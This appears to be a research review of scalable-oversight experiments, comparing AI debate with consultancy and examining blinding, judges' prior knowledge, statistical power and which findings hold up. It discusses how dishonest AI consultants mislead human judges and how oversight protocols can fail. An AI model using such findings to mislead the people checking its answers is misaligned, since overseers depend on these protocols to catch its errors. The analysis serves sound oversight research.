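Suppose 50 judges hear one model and guess which of two models it was. If 20 are right, 10 are wrong and 20 don't know, the index is (20 − 10) / 50 = 0.20. The index is 1 if every judge is right, −1 if every judge is wrong, and 0 on average if they guess at random. A score of 0.20 would result if a fifth of the judges recognised the model and the rest split their guesses evenly or were unsure.

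*Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) reports that researchers often treat blinding index scores between −0.2 and 0.2 as successful blinding or, less strictly, scores between −0.3 and 0.3. These limits are conventions with no theoretical basis. With only 50 judges, a score of 0.20 has a 95% interval of about −0.01 to 0.41, so it could mean either no recognition or a serious failure of blinding.

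Muñoz Laguna and colleagues include a larger trial, in which cardiologists guessed whether AI or a sonographer had made the initial reading of a scan. The cardiologists did slightly better than chance. The index was 0.07 for the AI readings and 0.09 for the sonographers', with over 1,700 guesses in each arm.

The older James index, from 1996, combines the arms into one number. If D is the share of people who don't know, W is the share of actual guesses that are wrong, and E is the share that would be wrong by chance, then for two arms

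James index = [1 + D + (1 − D) × (W − E) / E] / 2

It runs from 0, when everyone guesses right, to 1, when everyone is unsure. Random guessing gives 0.5, and researchers usually regard anything higher as success. This makes the index very sensitive to how many people say "don't know". Suppose both arms have the 50 judges from the example, and the experimenters then make the unsure judges choose, with half of them choosing correctly:

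| | "Don't know" allowed | Everyone must guess |
|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, unsure (each arm) | 20, 10, 20 | 30, 20, 0 |
| Bang index (each arm) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| James index | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The judges know the same amount in both columns, but the James index indicates successful blinding in one and failed blinding in the other. How often people say "don't know" also depends heavily on who asks them. In the heart trial, 29% of patients gave that answer at one site and 72% at another. Petroff and colleagues therefore recommend not offering that option.

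They also propose a simpler index, the difference between the arms in the share of people who guess a particular treatment. In consultancy, this index is zero when judges are equally trusting of honest and dishonest consultants, but the Bang index is not. Suppose judges must guess, before reading anything, whether their consultant is honest, and 40 out of 50 in each arm say yes. Nothing has leaked, and the simpler index is 80% − 80% = 0. The Bang index is 0.60 for the honest consultants and −0.60 for the dishonest ones, which could be misread as a failure of blinding.

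Of these methods, only the James index works well for three or more models, since it allows more than two arms. For most oversight experiments, it would be clearer to report how often judges named the right model and how often they would have named it by chance.

### Why medical guidelines stopped asking for these tests

The CONSORT checklist for reporting trials once asked researchers who had evaluated the success of blinding to describe how they did it. Sackett (2007), in *Measuring the success of blinding in RCTs*, reported that this item was about to be dropped, and the 2010 and 2025 checklists do not include it. In two reviews of blinded trials, only 2% and 8% of trials had tested whether the blinding succeeded, and those tests suggested that it worked half of the time or less.

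The reason is that patients usually know whether they got better. Suppose that in a perfectly blinded trial, 80 of 100 patients recover on the drug and 40 of 100 on the placebo. If everyone who recovers guesses "drug" and everyone else guesses "placebo", the Bang index is 0.60 in the drug arm and 0.20 in the placebo arm. These values suggest that the blinding failed, but they arise only because the drug works.

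Some researchers regret the change. *Do randomized clinical trials with inadequate blinding report enhanced placebo effects* argues that dropping the item made it harder to learn how patients' expectations shape results. It also acknowledges that nobody knows whether patients identify their treatment because it works or report better results because they have identified it. Petroff and colleagues think the test is still useful if researchers question patients soon after treatment, before any benefit shows. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* does not require tests, but it asks researchers who run them to report the findings in full and adds that testing before the trial may help prevent blinding failures.

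In an oversight experiment, the problem is even worse when judges guess which debater was honest. The honest debater defends the correct answer, so asking a judge after the debate which debater was honest is the same as asking for the verdict. Judges in the human debates run by Michael and colleagues were right 84% of the time, which would give a Bang index of 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68. By medical standards this would be a severe failure of blinding, but it may only mean that debate helped judges find the correct answer.

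Judges should guess which side is honest before they read the transcript. By then they have seen only the question, the answers, and perhaps the screen layout and the host's behaviour, so if they guess better than chance, at least one of these revealed information about which side is honest. Cues within the transcript need a different test, such as showing new judges a version with the substance removed. Judges can guess the model or the hypothesis after giving their verdict, because these guesses are not the outcome being measured. They should do so before learning whether their verdict was right, because a judge who has just learned that they were fooled may assume that the speaker was a famous model.

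### Correcting for answers judges already had

If the checks reveal a leak, experimenters can estimate what the result would have been without it. Suppose judges already know the answers to a share k of the questions and get all of those right. They answer the rest with accuracy a, which is what the experiment is supposed to measure. Then

observed accuracy = k + (1 − k) × a

and rearranging gives

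a = (observed accuracy − k) / (1 − k)

This is the same arithmetic as for people who answer what they know and defer to a model on the rest, with the protocol's accuracy in place of the model's. We can estimate k from the accuracy of naive judges. On questions with two answers, they guess right on half of those they don't know, so their accuracy is k + (1 − k) / 2, and k is twice their accuracy minus 1. If every naive judge must choose an answer, k also equals the Bang index.

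In the study by Khan and colleagues, naive human judges were right 60% of the time, which implies a k of 0.2. Human judges scored 88% with debate and 78% with consultancy. The corrected figures are (0.88 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 85% for debate and (0.78 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 72.5% for consultancy. The correction lowers both scores but widens debate's lead from 10 points to 12.5. Using one k for both is reasonable because the same questions appeared under each protocol. The AI judges need no correction because their naive accuracy was no better than guessing.

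A leak that is equal in both arms hides part of any real difference between them, and an unequal leak can create a false difference. Suppose judges would be right 70% of the time under both protocols, but already know a fifth of the answers in one arm. That arm scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76%, while the other scores 70%. Correcting both arms by their average k would not remove the false difference, so experimenters need to estimate k separately for each arm, which they can do if they record judges' priors in every session.

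### Where the correction goes wrong

The formula assumes that judges either know an answer or have no idea. But naive judges can beat chance without knowing the answer if the wrong answers are implausible. The 60% accuracy that Khan and colleagues found probably reflects weak hunches about wording more than knowledge of old science fiction.

A hunch helps less reliably than knowledge. If judges forget their hunches as soon as they read a good argument, the original 88% and 78% need no correction. At the other extreme, judges might make mistakes only when a debate leaves them undecided, and then always follow their hunch, which is right 60% of the time. To score 88%, they would have to be undecided on 30% of the questions, since 70% + 0.6 × 30% = 88%. Without the hunch they would get half of those questions right and score 85%, the same as the corrected figure. So if hunches explain the naive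 score, and all are about equally weak, the true figure for debate is between 85% and 88%. The same reasoning gives 72.5% to 78% for consultancy.

Judges' stated probabilities help distinguish knowledge from hunches. Judges who know a fifth of the answers will be very confident about those and near 50% on the rest, while judges with only hunches will rarely be far from 50%. In the 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, nearly all the priors were close to 50%, so the judges evidently knew very few answers.

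The formula also assumes that judges never give up an answer they know. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the mainstream judges became less accurate after a consultancy, so some must have abandoned correct answers. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, but if judges can be talked out of answers they know, the formula subtracts too much.

The correction doesn't work when judges start below chance, because k, the share of answers they already know, comes out negative. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the debate judges were right 41.3% of the time beforehand, which gives a k of −17%. These judges held misconceptions, so the change from their prior beliefs is a better measure of how much debate helped them.

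A naive score of exactly 50% also does not prove that nothing leaked, because a naive arm measures only what the question and answers reveal. It cannot detect a judge who consults a chatbot halfway through a debate or who notices that the dishonest side writes longer speeches.

Finally, the naive score is itself an estimate. The 480 verdicts collected by Khan and colleagues came from only 24 questions, and a few unusually easy ones could have raised the average. A margin of ten points in either direction is plausible, and the corrected results depend on it considerably:

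| True naive accuracy | k | Debate, corrected | Consultancy, corrected | Debate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 88% | 78% | 10 points |
| 60% | 0.2 | 85% | 72.5% | 12.5 points |
| 70% | 0.4 | 80% | 63% | 17 points |

Debate leads in every row, so this uncertainty does not change which method comes out ahead. It matters much more for estimating how accurate judges would be on questions they could not guess. Experimenters should report the uncorrected figures as their main result and the corrected ones as a range.

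### How many verdicts a comparison needs

Even a perfectly blinded experiment can miss a real difference if it is too small. The chance of detecting a difference of a given size is called the power of an experiment, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For two arms of equal size and the usual 5% significance threshold, the number of verdicts needed in each arm is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

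where p₁ and p₂ are the expected accuracies. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², in which 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power.

A new study would need 257 verdicts per arm (7.85 × (0.1344 + 0.1924) / 0.01) to detect the difference between the 84% and 74% accuracy that Michael and colleagues found with human speakers. A repeat with the original 154 debates and 96 consultancies would have only about a 46% chance of detecting a real ten-point lead.

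The true lead may well be smaller, because studies that only just reach significance tend to overestimate the effect. If debate judges are right 80% of the time and consultancy judges 74%, the requirement rises to 769 verdicts per arm. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* recommends that researchers report the accuracy they expected in each arm, the source of those expectations, the significance threshold, the power and any allowance for dropouts. It also advises against calculating power afterwards from a study's own results to explain why a difference was not significant.

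Even a leak that affects both arms equally and favours neither protocol increases the number of verdicts an experiment needs. At the corrected accuracies for Khan and colleagues, 85% and 72.5%, a study would need 165 verdicts per arm. At the observed 88% and 78%, it would need 218, about a third more.

These numbers assume that every verdict is independent. In practice, experiments reuse judges and questions. Khan and colleagues collected 953 verdicts in their main test from 21 people and 47 questions. A second verdict from the same judge adds less information than a verdict from someone new, because a good judge will probably be right both times. The usual adjustment multiplies the required number by

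1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of verdicts per judge in an arm, and ρ measures how alike those verdicts are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than verdicts from different judges, and 1 if each judge is always right or always wrong. A ρ of 0.05 would mean that judges' true accuracies typically differ from the average by about nine points. The same adjustment applies to questions, where ρ is probably higher because some questions are much harder than others. With invented but plausible values, the 257 verdicts become:

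| Verdicts in each arm | Multiplier | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| New judge and new question every time | 1 | 257 |
| Ten per judge, ρ = 0.05 | 1.45 | 373 |
| Five per question, ρ = 0.2 | 1.8 | 463 |
| Both | 2.25 | 579 |

This also explains the wide margin around the naive score. There were about 20 naive verdicts per question, so with a ρ of 0.2 the multiplier is 4.8. The 480 verdicts would then carry as much information as about 100 independent ones, which gives a margin of roughly ten points either way.

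The table applies when each judge and each question belongs to only one arm. If both arms use the same questions, question difficulty affects both scores equally and largely cancels out of the comparison. Judges' skill also largely cancels out if every judge works under both protocols, but this reveals to judges that the experiment compares the protocols. Fewer verdicts may then be enough, though differences in how much debate helps each judge still add some uncertainty. The exact reduction is hard to calculate by hand, so experimenters can use pilot data to simulate the planned study many times and count how often it detects the difference.

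## Which debate and consultancy findings hold up

The best way to learn how much blinding matters would be to run the same protocol with blinded and unblinded judges. No published oversight experiment appears to have done this. No independent team appears to have repeated a human debate study with the same design either, although Bowman and colleagues reran their own sandwiching experiment with a stronger model. The only evidence therefore comes from comparing studies that also differ in their questions, speakers and judges. MetaBLIND, which compared separate medical trials, had the same limitation.

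On this evidence, the best-supported finding is that judges do better with debate than with assigned consultancy, and the least supported is that people working with a model outperform the model alone.

### Debates about a text the judge can skim

Parrish and colleagues ran the two 2022 experiments in which short debates did not help. People wrote the arguments, and judges had 90 seconds to look at them and at the QuALITY story. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), each argument came with quotations, which judges could click to jump to that part of the story. Everything then disappeared, and judges had another 30 seconds to answer.

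In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the writers also answered each other's arguments. Judges who saw the story and the quotations but no arguments were the most accurate. They were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.1% of the time, and abstained on the rest. Poor arguments do not explain this result, because a sample rated by the researchers averaged above seven out of ten, and the arguments for correct answers were better than those for incorrect ones.

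More likely, as Michael and colleagues suggested, judges learned more from skimming the story than from the debaters, and they could use the quotations to find where to look. The early judges in the single-turn study were also good readers, since they had passed a reading test that only 77 of 140 candidates passed. Judges who are right three quarters of the time without arguments have less to gain from a debate than judges who are guessing. Both studies came out before ChatGPT, so the judges could not have asked it for help.

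These results are good evidence that a short debate adds little for a judge who can check the source, but weak evidence about a judge who can't.

### Debates about a hidden text

Debate helped judges who could not see the story. Michael and colleagues found this with human debaters, and Khan and colleagues then tested AI debaters with judges from outside the research team. Khan's team hired 30 people through an annotation company, trained them for several weeks and kept 21. It chose them by how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts, without consulting the answer key.

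The debaters were two copies of GPT-4-Turbo with almost identical instructions. For each argument, the model wrote 16 versions, and another copy picked the one most likely to convince a judge. The researchers randomised which debater defended the correct answer and where that answer appeared on the screen. Judges never saw the same story twice and received no feedback after training, so they had little chance to learn from one session how to spot the honest side in the next.

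Khan and colleagues found that judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and answers. They ran each protocol in two forms, one in which judges could question the speakers and one in which they read a finished transcript. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in both forms (p = 0.048 with live questions and p = 0.001 with transcripts). Being able to ask questions did not make debate judges more accurate.

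The blinding's one known weakness was that models defending a wrong answer often conceded, as Khan and colleagues found while developing the experiment. Rewording a small part of the consultant's instructions affected another 3% of the questions. The researchers chose QuALITY partly because its long stories contain many quotations that seem to support a wrong answer, which makes concessions less common. Any remaining concessions would have raised accuracy under both protocols, and would have distorted debate's lead only if they were more common under one than the other.

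### Judges with beliefs of their own

Judges bring their own opinions to real subjects. Researchers deliberately recruited judges with such opinions for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They screened 650 candidates on Prolific and chose 34 who held mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of those views. Each judge first decided whether a claim was true or false, then spent three rounds questioning either two opposing copies of GPT-4o or a single consultant, and then answered again. The study included 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

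Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Debate's final lead was 15 points among mainstream judges. Among sceptics it was only 5 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2). The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judges of claims about climate change and reports a lead for debate of 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The lead on climate claims was therefore apparently much smaller than the overall 10-point lead on the first subject.

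Consultancy did so badly because dishonest consultants often misled judges. In the published breakdown, judges were right in 84% of the sessions where the consultant defended the correct answer and 37% of those where it did not. When a dishonest consultant contradicted a judge who had been right, the judge gave up the correct answer about half the time.

Judges were less blind to the answers here than in the hidden-text studies, because they remembered the pandemic and the claims came from a public dataset. They also took part several times, so a session about masks might have helped them judge a later claim about masks. But their starting accuracy was similar under both protocols.

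A more specific concern is that the debates may have had more careful judges. Judges completed an average of 6.6 consultancies and 8.8 debates each, which implies that about 68 people judged consultancies but only about 51 judged debates. If the roughly 17 people missing from the debates were less careful than the others, debate would look better than it is. The 896 verdicts also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones, because judges and claims were reused. With the illustrative values from the earlier sample-size calculation, the ten-point lead would still be unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.02).

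Carro and colleagues used unfamiliar subjects instead, so their judges had weaker opinions. Claude Opus 4.5 was both debater and consultant, and the instructions ruled out the internet, chatbots and books. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 debate judges (p = 0.028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 consultancy judges. Consultancy still raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

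A gain in one group and none in the other does not prove that the groups differ. Carro and colleagues do not report a statistical test of debate against consultancy for human judges, and their only direct comparison is between two kinds of debate. But their percentages imply that 53 of the 92 debate judges and 39 of the 80 consultancy judges ended with the right answer. If the two protocols worked equally well, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four.

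The 19-point difference in how much the two groups changed is clearer (p ≈ 0.03, not adjusted for the number of tests). The debate judges' lower starting point may explain part of it, because people whose first guesses were unlucky usually do better when they guess again, even if they have learned nothing.

There are two ways to make the starting points more equal using the published data. One is to include only judges who held a true general belief about the topic. The other is to add people who read a debate and gave a verdict before discussing it in a group, which brings the number of debate judges to 324.

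| Judges compared | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after | Debate's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main groups | 41% → 58% | 51% → 49% | 9 points (p ≈ 0.25) |
| True general belief only | 62% → 70% | 60% → 58% | 12 points (p ≈ 0.23) |
| All who judged a debate alone first | 48% → 59% | 51% → 49% | 10 points (p ≈ 0.11) |

Debate's lead over consultancy barely depends on how the groups are chosen, but it is never statistically clear. Carro and colleagues also do not say that they assigned people to protocols at random. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that debate improved on people's prior beliefs, but weaker evidence that it beat consultancy.

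### What each study hid from its judges

In the table below, "hidden" means that the researchers kept the fact from judges and there is no known leak. "Unclear" means that the study's main description does not establish whether the fact was hidden.

| Study | Correct answer | Honest side | Model and its record | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, both studies | Partly hidden: judges could skim the text | Hidden | No model | Unclear |
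| Bowman and colleagues | Partly hidden: judges knew many answers | No assigned sides | Feedback revealed the record | Unclear |
| Michael and colleagues, human speakers | Hidden | Hidden | No model | Six participants were researchers |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | Hidden | Partly hidden: GPT-4 lied badly | Judges discussed its habits | Six participants were researchers |
| NYU code debates | Mostly hidden | Clumsy lies often revealed it | Unclear | Unclear |
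| Khan and colleagues | Mostly hidden: 60% right without help | Mostly hidden: models sometimes conceded | Unclear | Unclear |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Partly hidden: judges knew the subject | Hidden | Unclear | Unclear |
| Recchia and colleagues, 192 people | Mostly hidden: 55% right without help | Judges could ask for the model's own answer | Judges knew it was usually right | Unclear |
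| Recchia and colleagues, 106 people | Partly hidden: judges searched online | No assigned sides | Judges knew it was usually right | Unclear |
| Liu and colleagues | Mostly hidden: the stories were public | Partly hidden: speaking order never changed within a story | Unclear | Hidden until the verdict |
| Carro and colleagues | Hidden | Hidden | Unclear | Partly hidden: the first page described the study's purpose |

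Researchers have hidden the correct answer from judges more carefully than any other fact. Only Liu and colleagues clearly hid the study's purpose, and no study is known to have hidden all four facts. The missing information about model identity matters mainly for consultancy.

### Debate against assigned consultancy

Six comparisons with human judges bear on whether debate beats assigned consultancy:

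| Study and speakers | Debate | Consultancy | Debate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people | 84% | 74% | 10 points |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | 88% | 78% | 10 points |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, GPT-4o on COVID-19 | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 49% | 9 points |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | −2 points |
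| NYU code debates, both pilots | 80% | 95% | −15 points |

The two results against debate are weak. The 95% interval for the GPT-4 result runs from about −15 to +10 points, so it does not rule out a debate lead as large as those in the other four results. The NYU pilots produced only 20 verdicts per protocol. In both cases the consultants also lied unconvincingly, which probably made consultancy look better than it was. Leaked cues therefore explain these two results better than they explain debate's lead in the other four.

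A leak could create a false lead for debate only if it helped debate judges more than consultancy judges. Researchers' expectations might have created such a lead in the 2023 study, where some of the researchers were judges, but they are a less likely explanation for the results of Khan and colleagues, whose judges were outsiders. In the COVID-19 study, fewer people judged debates than consultancies, and in the 2026 study, the two groups differed in pay and initial accuracy. Each of these flaws could have affected its study's result, but it would be a coincidence if such different flaws had all produced a lead of about ten points. A shared cause is still possible. For example, researchers who found no lead may have been less likely to publish.

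Debate may also win because judges hear both sides, which has nothing to do with blinding. Recchia and colleagues point out that Arnesen and colleagues, who trained models to debate, also tested a "double consultancy", in which the judge read separate arguments for both answers but neither speaker replied to the other. This was the strongest alternative to debate that they tested. None of the human studies in the table included it, so they cannot show how much of debate's lead comes from debaters exposing each other's errors.

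Debate's lead over consultancy might grow as models become more persuasive. When Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive arguments, AI judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. If people respond the same way, a more persuasive consultant would mislead them more often, while a more persuasive honest debater would be better at keeping them from being misled.

The evidence favors debate over assigned consultancy when the speakers have information the judge lacks. The size of debate's advantage is less certain because most of the studies reused a small number of judges.

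### Debate against no help

Khan and colleagues found the largest gain over no help, 28 points. Correcting for what judges could guess barely changes the figure for debate. A more serious possibility is that judges pasted the debaters' quotations into a search engine, which naive judges could not do. But AI judges, which had no search engine, also improved by 28 points, from 48% to 76%. This suggests that debates alone can produce a gain of that size.

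In the two studies without a hidden text, judges could have improved simply because they answered each question twice. They had time to think again or search online, and some would have corrected bad guesses anyway. But consultancy judges had the same opportunities and did not improve. In Carro and colleagues' study, 58 of the 324 people who judged a debate alone changed from a wrong answer to the right one, and only 25 changed in the other direction. Chance would produce such an uneven split less than once in a thousand experiments.

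But the gains were much smaller in these studies, at 7 points for claims about COVID-19 and about 10 for the unfamiliar subjects. Hiding the text from the judge seems to make debate look more useful than it would be elsewhere, because the judge starts with almost no information and one quotation can settle the question.

Experiments with AI judges show the same dependence more clearly:

- Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 judge debates between copies of itself on ten sets of questions without a hidden text. It did worse than when it answered alone on every set except one about common misconceptions. Claude 2, a weaker model, also failed to benefit from judging GPT-4's debates.
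- Kenton and colleagues found that debate did not consistently beat direct answers on tasks without a hidden text.
- *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports a benefit only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.
- In the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a decline that could be due to chance. Both models already knew most of the answers.

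The debaters need an advantage over the judge, and hiding a text from the judge guarantees one. Using a text also lets software verify the debaters' quotations. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only the arguments, AI judges became less accurate, because a debater with the wrong answer could more easily make things up. In many real disputes, nobody can check the evidence so easily.

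Debate doesn't always lead judges to the right answer, even when the text is hidden from them. Judges in the study by Liu and colleagues were right only about 52% of the time overall, assuming each detective story had a similar number of judges. The researchers had rewritten many of the debates to make one side manipulative, and they had no comparison group of judges working without help, so their result doesn't contradict the others. It does suggest that the quality of the debate matters as much as the format.

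When Parrish and colleagues tested short debates, judges with access to the text did at least as well without the arguments as with them. Together, the human studies support debate as a substitute for evidence the judge cannot examine, but they offer little support for adding debate when the judge can examine the evidence.

### Debate against open consultancy

Only one experiment with people, a 192-person study by Recchia and colleagues, comes close to comparing debate with open consultancy, where the model chooses its own answer. People who first read GPT-3.5's arguments for both answers scored 73%, and the others scored 69%. The interval for this difference runs from about −2 to +10 points, so the result is consistent with either a useful benefit or none.

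In an unplanned comparison, the paired arguments helped people when GPT-3.5 had initially been wrong, much as open debate had helped the AI judges tested by Kenton and colleagues. Unlike those AI judges, people did not become less accurate when the model had initially been right.

The blinding in this study probably worked against debate. Participants knew the model was usually right, and they could ask for its answer with one click. Anyone who copied that answer would have scored about 75% in either group. Hiding the model's preferred answer from judges would test the debate itself more directly.

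Debate's ten-point lead over assigned consultancy cannot fill this gap, because assigned consultants lie half of the time. The COVID-19 study shows how much this matters. Its judges were right 84% of the time with an honest consultant and 37% with a dishonest one. If they had responded in the same way to a consultant that chose its own answer, and that consultant was right a share p of the time, their accuracy would have been

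0.37 + 0.47 × p

This reaches debate's 70% when p is about 0.7. A consultant that chose correctly more often than that would have matched or beaten debate. GPT-4o might not have done so, because AI judges were right on only about 70% of these claims after reading debates. With human speakers, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 86%, assuming the consultants in the 2023 study defended right and wrong answers equally often. A speaker who has read the whole story could plausibly reach that.

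Open consultancy's accuracy comes largely from the model's own reliability, so that accuracy does not make it the safer method. Judges in the COVID-19 study rejected a wrong answer only 37% of the time. It is still unknown whether debate would protect people better when a generally reliable model is wrong, because the best human evidence is an unplanned comparison with a 2023 model.

### People with a model against the model alone

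The main support for this claim is the 2022 sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people using a model beat both the model alone and people working alone. The participants' prior knowledge could account for the whole gain on the exam questions. It explains the gain on the reading questions less easily, but there the participants could look at the story and check the model's quotations, which a supervisor of a more capable system might not be able to do.

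Both experiments by Recchia and colleagues suggest the opposite. The 192 people who worked with GPT-3.5 scored 71% overall, significantly below the model's 75% (p = 0.007). In the 106-person experiment, people who saw GPT-4's answers and had 20 minutes to research online did not beat the model either. Judges in both experiments knew the model was usually right, which may have discouraged them from rejecting its answers. But when people know less than the model, rejecting more of its answers can lower their scores as easily as raise them.

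The gap in ability between the person and the model may explain why the results differ. In 2022, people and the model were equally good at the exam questions, whereas in the 192-person experiment the model was 20 points better. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 106 experiments on people working with AI, which found that the combination usually beat either one alone when people were better at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The 192-person experiment is more relevant to scalable oversight, which is meant for models that know more than their supervisors.

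A good questioner might still get more accurate answers from a model than a direct question does. Recchia and colleagues had GPT-3.5 imitate each participant's way of questioning it on 72 new questions. Its accuracy rose from 75% to 84.9% when it imitated one person who had held unusually long conversations. But this was the best score among 192 participants, and luck alone could have produced it. The researchers suspect that the long exchanges mainly gave the model more steps to correct itself, which would not help against a model deliberately hiding an error.

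Human debate judges have not outperformed the models either. In the study by Khan and colleagues, people scored 88% with debate, while an AI judge that could read the story scored 92.5%. On the questions written by Carro and colleagues, commercial models answering alone outscored people who had read a debate by a much wider margin. These experiments forced one debater to defend a wrong answer, so they were not designed to beat a model that was trying to answer correctly. Anyone who could trust the model would have got more answers right by asking it directly.
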